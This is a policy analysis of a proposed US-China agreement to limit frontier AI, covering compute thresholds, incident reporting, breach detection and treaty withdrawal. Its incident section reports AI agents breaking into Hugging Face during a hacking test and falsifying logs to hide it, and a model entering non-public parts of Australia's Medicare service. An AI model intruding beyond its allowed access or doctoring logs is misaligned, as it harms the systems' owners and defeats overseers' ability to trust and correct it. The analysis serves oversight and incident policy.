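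The lag also changes quickly. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, since the benchmarks covered more than cyber attacks and Epoch's later cyber estimate falls within his range. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China might be nine months behind because Washington had restricted chip rental in Asia and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

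Training with less compute has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's index gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, a score of 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it calls the second figure speculative. The weapons rule's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would miss Kimi K2.5, as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, two other leading Chinese models of that winter. Without its second trigger, a short screening test, the rule could cover most American frontier models but few Chinese ones.

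Some of these savings come from training on another model's outputs. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that this can reduce the compute needed several times over, but probably not tenfold, though its author calls the evidence patchy. Smaller copies also perform worse. DeepSeek's R1 model correctly answered 71.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions. A copy with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's outputs, answered 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8 percent. The essay concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up completely, whether they copy or invent.

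The frontier may stay concentrated in a few firms for years while each dangerous ability spreads within months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. A rule that covered only the leading American firms would give defenders perhaps four to eight months before an open-weight model could match a dangerous ability in those firms' models. To delay the spread further, the agreement has to bind open-weight developers as well, and most of the leading ones are Chinese.

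### Whether verification would protect the incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often say that large companies welcome rules because smaller competitors cannot afford them. If the tests and audits under an agreement cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026, but 10 percent for a start-up that spends $100 million. If the two governments also had to approve every large purchase of chips, a newcomer would depend on officials who knew the existing companies well.

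Lawfare notes that Amodei has argued for rules that spare small companies not at the frontier. Anthropic's proposals for American law apply above a threshold, with the criteria reviewed at least once a year, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Companies above the threshold would publish a risk report every six months and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic's paid arrangement with Accenture would not meet the requirement for an evaluator without financial ties.

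A threshold protects small developers from the cost of testing, but a company that grows past it faces the full cost just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Governments could soften this by funding the tests through a levy proportional to each developer's compute, so that OpenAI would pay most of the bill. The levy would also mean that evaluators' income didn't depend on pleasing any one company.

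Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because a rule that required companies to monitor every copy of a model would outlaw their way of doing business and remove the cheapest competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face. Beijing would see this as an attempt to protect American companies. A fairer rule would judge open and closed models by the danger each adds on release. Open models would still fail more often, because anybody can strip out their safeguards.

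Some American supporters of a slowdown give Beijing further grounds for suspicion. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's September essay, which says that keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" is a key part of the plan. Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Chinese officials would see an agreement negotiated on that basis as a way to make their companies' second place permanent. They would at least want an expiry date and limits that apply equally to the leader.

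The standards will matter as much as the thresholds. The six signatories of the White House accord meet to write them, and two, Google and Nvidia, also sell the chips or computing power that smaller developers need. Competition law normally restricts agreements among rivals to limit production, so companies that coordinated a slowdown might need a legal exemption. The government could limit the exemption to safety information and require that smaller and open-weight developers take part. More participants would slow the meetings and give companies that want weak standards more allies.

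Verification could also concentrate power in governments. Officials who can see what every large data centre is doing could use that knowledge against a company they dislike. Devices that report only one agreed fact would limit what officials see. The rival state's right to examine the devices offers some further protection, since a hidden function would alarm that state too, but it offers none against a function that suits both governments.

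## Handling incidents and suspected breaches, and ending the agreement

Even if both governments sign in good faith, sooner or later an AI system will act across a border without anyone having ordered it to, or one side will see signs on its instruments that the other is cheating. The governments need to agree beforehand how to talk about such events, how much evidence justifies a response, and how either can leave the agreement. So far they have started only on the first of these, with the AI incident channel announced in September 2026.

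### What the incident channel still lacks

On 20 September, the United States proposed the channel for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still did not specify which incidents to report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent wanted swift warnings, but that does not specify a deadline.

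Experts disagree about the threshold for notification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices, while Chan's would miss intrusions that did little damage but looked hostile. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, want thresholds that identify incidents countries must contain together. They add that a threshold works only if someone has the data to tell when an event has crossed it.

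Reporting deadlines would need to vary by incident. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the government under attack might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference, according to experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. A notice about an incident involving a civilian system could take a few days and would be more useful if somebody had checked the facts first.

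A channel also needs people who will answer. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and China did not answer a crisis call during the 2023 balloon incident. The bilateral format is probably not to blame, since an expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) thinks China prefers private bilateral channels for serious messages.

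The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a defence telephone link. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds these lacking in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 may be a better model. Their staff were on duty around the clock and exchanged notices in standard formats. IAPS draws a similar lesson from US-China military talks on safety at sea, which have lasted because the meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

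Neither government can report incidents that its companies have not disclosed to it. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, that bills to require it have stalled in Congress, and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadlines. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on reporting mechanisms but is not a regulator. Beijing has more power over its companies, but so many agencies share oversight of them that Washington might not know which one to contact.

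### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases

In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. VOA reported that they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If Washington had owed Beijing a notice within 72 hours of the start of the attack, it would have been due on 14 July, six days before OpenAI's discovery. A 72-hour period starting at that discovery would have ended on 23 July, more than a month before OpenAI and METR published their reports.

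A two-part notice would suit such a case. The first part would report an attack of unknown origin as soon as the victim discovered it, and the second would name the source once the developer had checked its records. Hugging Face could have supplied the first part and OpenAI the second, but the US government would have needed to hear from them before it could supply either.

Both companies are American, so China's right to a notice depends on the threshold. China was entitled to one under Triolo's threshold, because the agents entered computers in one of the two countries, but under Chan's it would depend on the damage. Beijing would have had good reason to want a notice, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and agents that escaped one test might have entered Chinese systems next.

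The second case began in June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government didn't hear about the incident until September.

Starting the notice period at discovery might not have helped, because a company that never checks its agents' outside connections will discover nothing and never have to give notice. The rule should therefore also set a deadline for reviewing those connections. With seven days for the review and 72 hours for the notice, Canberra would have heard by 10 July at the latest.

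A channel between Washington and Beijing does not entitle Australia to be notified. But if the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have discovered an American intrusion into a government health system and might reasonably have suspected espionage. Because the incident did no serious harm, Chan's threshold could have excluded it. Any intrusion into another government's systems should therefore be reportable, whatever the damage.

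The victim may not believe an honest notice, and a state that has ordered an attack can send a notice calling it an accident. The sender can make its account more credible by including details the victim can check, such as exact times and internet addresses. But those details may expose the victim's weak points or the developer's methods, and Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well both sides protect them.

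### How much an alarm proves

Somebody usually sees an incident, but a government often has to infer a breach from instruments that make mistakes. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of breaching the agreement in any year, and one layer of checks raises an alarm in 90 percent of years with a breach and 10 percent of years without one.

In 1,000 such years there would be 50 breaches, and 45 of them would trigger an alarm. The other 950 years would produce 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms would be genuine, so a single alarm would mean a 32 percent chance of a breach. Most alarms would be false, even though the layer is fairly accurate, because breaches are rare.

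If a second, independent layer of the same quality also raises an alarm, the probability of a breach rises to 81 percent, because the second layer would raise one in about 40 of the 45 genuine cases and about 10 of the 95 false ones. If the second layer raises no alarm, the probability returns to 5 percent, where it was before the first alarm.

The 81 percent figure is correct only if the two layers' errors are independent. A faulty network that slows a training run may set off both a power sensor, because the job is taking too long, and a check of chip-hours, because some of the time is unexplained. If the second layer has a 50 percent chance of a false alarm whenever the first has one, the probability of a breach after two alarms is only 46 percent. If the second layer always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 32 percent.

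A power reading and an employee's testimony are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, unless the employee has heard about the reading. Verifiers should therefore withhold each layer's results from the people running the other layers until all have reported. Governments should be equally careful with intelligence, because two agencies may have relied on the same informant.

Rivals can also reason correctly from the same evidence and reach different conclusions, because they start with different suspicions. An official in Washington who starts with a 20 percent suspicion that China is cheating will put the probability of a breach at 95 percent after two independent alarms. An official in Beijing who starts with a 1 percent suspicion that his own government is cheating without his knowledge will put it at 45 percent. A third independent alarm would raise the Beijing official's estimate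 to 88 percent, so further evidence can narrow the gap even if the two never agree on a starting probability.

False alarms will be routine. If six independent layers of verification each raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years, a state that never cheats will face at least one in 47 percent of years. If states treated every alarm as a crisis, the agreement would probably not last long.

### From a query to a visit

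How sure a government should be of a breach before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly ending the agreement would do as much harm as ignoring a real breach, the government should end it only when a breach is more likely than not. A private query risks very little, so it makes sense after any alarm.

The ABM Treaty set up a standing commission where American and Soviet officials could raise such queries before making an accusation, though the commission had no power to rule on them. For AI, these queries could go through the incident channel if its staff had the technical knowledge to answer them.

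A query also gives a cheating state a chance to hide the evidence. The accused state should therefore have to send a hash of the relevant logs on the same day, before it can rewrite them. It would then have a fixed time to explain the alarm, for example by identifying a network fault that caused it.

If the explanation is not convincing, inspectors visit the site, re-run a sample of the work on trusted chips and talk to the staff. The visit should use a different kind of evidence from the one that raised the alarm, because checking the same power meter again, for example, would add very little.

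The whole process has to finish before a cheating state can catch up. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes work two years into a pause catches up in 5.74 months. Three 30-day steps would take about half that time, so the parties may want to allow ten days per step. They should also agree to treat a refused visit as evidence against the accused state but not proof, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes.

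### Responses without a court

States can normally take a confirmed violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so any response has to come from the injured state. Some strategists propose sabotage as a deterrent, but it would start a conflict that the agreement exists to avoid.

The mildest response is to suspend a similar obligation. If China refuses three of ten agreed visits, the United States can refuse three as well. But the United States is then left with fewer inspections just when it has most reason to look. If China had hidden a forbidden project in ten of 100 data centres, seven random visits would have a 53 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, down from 67 percent with ten. If China instead trained a model larger than the limits allow, the United States could suspend the limits and do the same. That would preserve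 the inspections but add to the danger that both sides wanted to reduce.

Trade measures hurt more, and governments can impose them quickly. The Commerce Department issued the US limits of 16 November on chip exports and remote access as an interim rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China could respond by restricting exports of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals that American manufacturers need.

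Both countries already use these measures against each other in their economic rivalry, so if Washington tightens chip controls after a suspected breach, Beijing may see the breach as a pretext. The tighter the controls already are, the less China has to lose from further tightening. The agreement could list which measures would follow a confirmed breach and what would end them. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press.

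A government can also publish its accusation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge groundless. Publicity works best when other countries can examine the evidence. A government that goes public after a single alarm like the one above will be wrong two times in three, and other governments may not believe it next time. The accusing government may also have to reveal an informant.

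A more drastic proposal is for the parties to hold keys jointly, so that large clusters run only while each party supplies its own. Either party could then stop a run it suspected of breaching the agreement within hours by withholding its key. It could also stop runs during a dispute over Taiwan, or by mistake, and a hacker who stole or destroyed a key might be able to stop them too. The damage would be smaller if the keys controlled only new training runs above an agreed size, so that hospitals and others could keep using existing models. If a third party held another key and any two of the three were enough, neither rival could stop the clusters alone, but they would have to find a third party they both trusted.

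As a last resort, a state can leave the agreement. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. No judge needs to confirm the breach first, so a state that simply wants to leave can also use the article by alleging a breach.

### How earlier treaties end

The best study of exit from an AI agreement is a July workshop paper by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke surveys earlier weapons and environmental treaties and finds that none sets a condition for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. The table gives these terms for six of the treaties.

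| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to withdraw | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for all parties |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months, with reasons | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal |
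| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | The United States in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, with reasons | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months, with reasons | Nobody, although Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |

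(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

Several of these treaties require a departing state to describe "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but this has not been much of an obstacle. To justify withdrawing, President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and North Korea cited American hostility. A state that can cheat without being caught has little reason to leave openly. The Biological Weapons Convention has lost no members, but the United States and Russia have each accused the other of breaking it, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted to past violations.

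### When to relax the limits

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the compute used to train a model. The cap rises in steps as the parties meet agreed conditions, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, whether a state can keep control of its own decisions, whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, and whether earlier treaties used something similar.

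A fixed end date is the easiest condition to verify, but it doesn't measure the danger, and companies would spend the last year preparing for the cap to end. A year without AI incidents is better but still weak evidence, because models under a cap may behave well when later ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

Progress in safety research is the condition most closely tied to the danger, but it is also the hardest to measure. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

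Finke recommends setting the limits now and the conditions later, since nobody can write a good condition today. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The ozone treaties were also made in stages, but in the opposite order. A 1985 convention committed its members mainly to research and cooperation, and binding limits followed two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI advances too quickly for governments to postpone them.

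The organisation would be a shared institution, although a modest one. Washington and Beijing could replace it with a joint commission that has equal numbers from each side and only makes proposals. A bigger weakness is what happens by default when the agreement's term ends. If an extension needs both parties' consent, a party that wants to end the limits can do so by refusing. An automatic two-year extension would give that party a reason to negotiate conditions, although it could still withdraw.

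Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap fixed. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in that time. A run of 10²⁵ operations at the end of the period could then produce a model that would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁷ at the start. Finke accepts that a cap slows AI development without stopping it, but at this rate the cap would become much less restrictive before anyone had agreed on a condition. The annual review of thresholds is therefore needed during the first period as well.

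### Whether four months' notice is right

Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. He has in mind a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a data centre for them. Members should have time to leave the agreement before the outsider catches up. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, while the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Four months is therefore the longest notice that protects members against the fastest builder. It is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

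The reasoning is sound but leaves out two delays that work in opposite directions. The members may not notice the construction at once. If they take two months, four months' notice frees them six months after construction began, which is two months after the data centre opens. The outsider must still train a model once the building is ready. If that takes three months, it reaches the cap seven months after construction began. The members will already have models at the cap when they are freed a month earlier, so they still have a small lead. With these figures four months' notice is about right, but an outsider who could train in one month would reach the cap before the members were free.

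An outsider may be able to rent chips in existing data centres instead of building its own. There would then be no construction time, and no practical notice period would be short enough. A register of chips and customers would protect the members better than a withdrawal clause in that case. Finke's recommendation also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such increases in compute, so good monitoring would permit a longer notice period.

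A short notice period is dangerous between the United States and China. Both already have data centres, so a party could prepare its code and data during the notice period and start a training run that the agreement had forbidden on the day it is free, before the other party has had enough time to respond. The risk from an outsider favours a short notice period, but the risk from the rival is a stronger reason for a long one because the rival has far more chips.

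The agreement could have separate rules for raising the cap and for withdrawing. If both parties agreed that an outsider was approaching the cap, they could raise it by a fixed step within weeks and keep inspecting each other. A party that wanted to leave would give at least six months' notice, and inspections would continue until the last day. But the parties would have to agree about what the outsider was doing, and one that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.

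Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is a strange example, since Japan ended the treaty by giving notice. A clause is probably still worth having, because a government that cannot leave openly may stay and cheat, giving its rival no notice.

### States that stay outside

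India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three are thought to have nuclear weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has signed the newer treaty that bans them. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because a state can gain by staying outside while its competitors hold back. Finke expects members to pressure such states, and thinks every country able to host frontier development would probably sign eventually.

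The members need only the countries with enough chips for a dangerous training run and those that make chips or chipmaking machines. A country that only hosts data centres could begin with a narrow promise to let both powers count the chips and identify the customers, and to allow no training run above the cap on its territory. In return, it would keep its access to advanced chips.

Full membership is harder to arrange. Five states that all inspect one another need 20 inspection arrangements, but eight are enough if the three newcomers accept inspectors from the United States and China and send none of their own. That is cheaper, but the newcomers would be inspected on terms that the United States and China had written, and India would be unlikely to agree. Sharing the inspection results with every member would make the terms somewhat fairer, as long as the results contained only the agreed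 facts.

New members also complicate changes to the cap. Finke suggests the parties could name a smaller group whose consent is enough to move to the next phase. Giving that role to Washington and Beijing would prevent newcomers from blocking a change, but would also give them less reason to join. As a compromise, each new member could vote on the conditions for relaxing the limits after, say, two years of inspections without an unresolved alarm.
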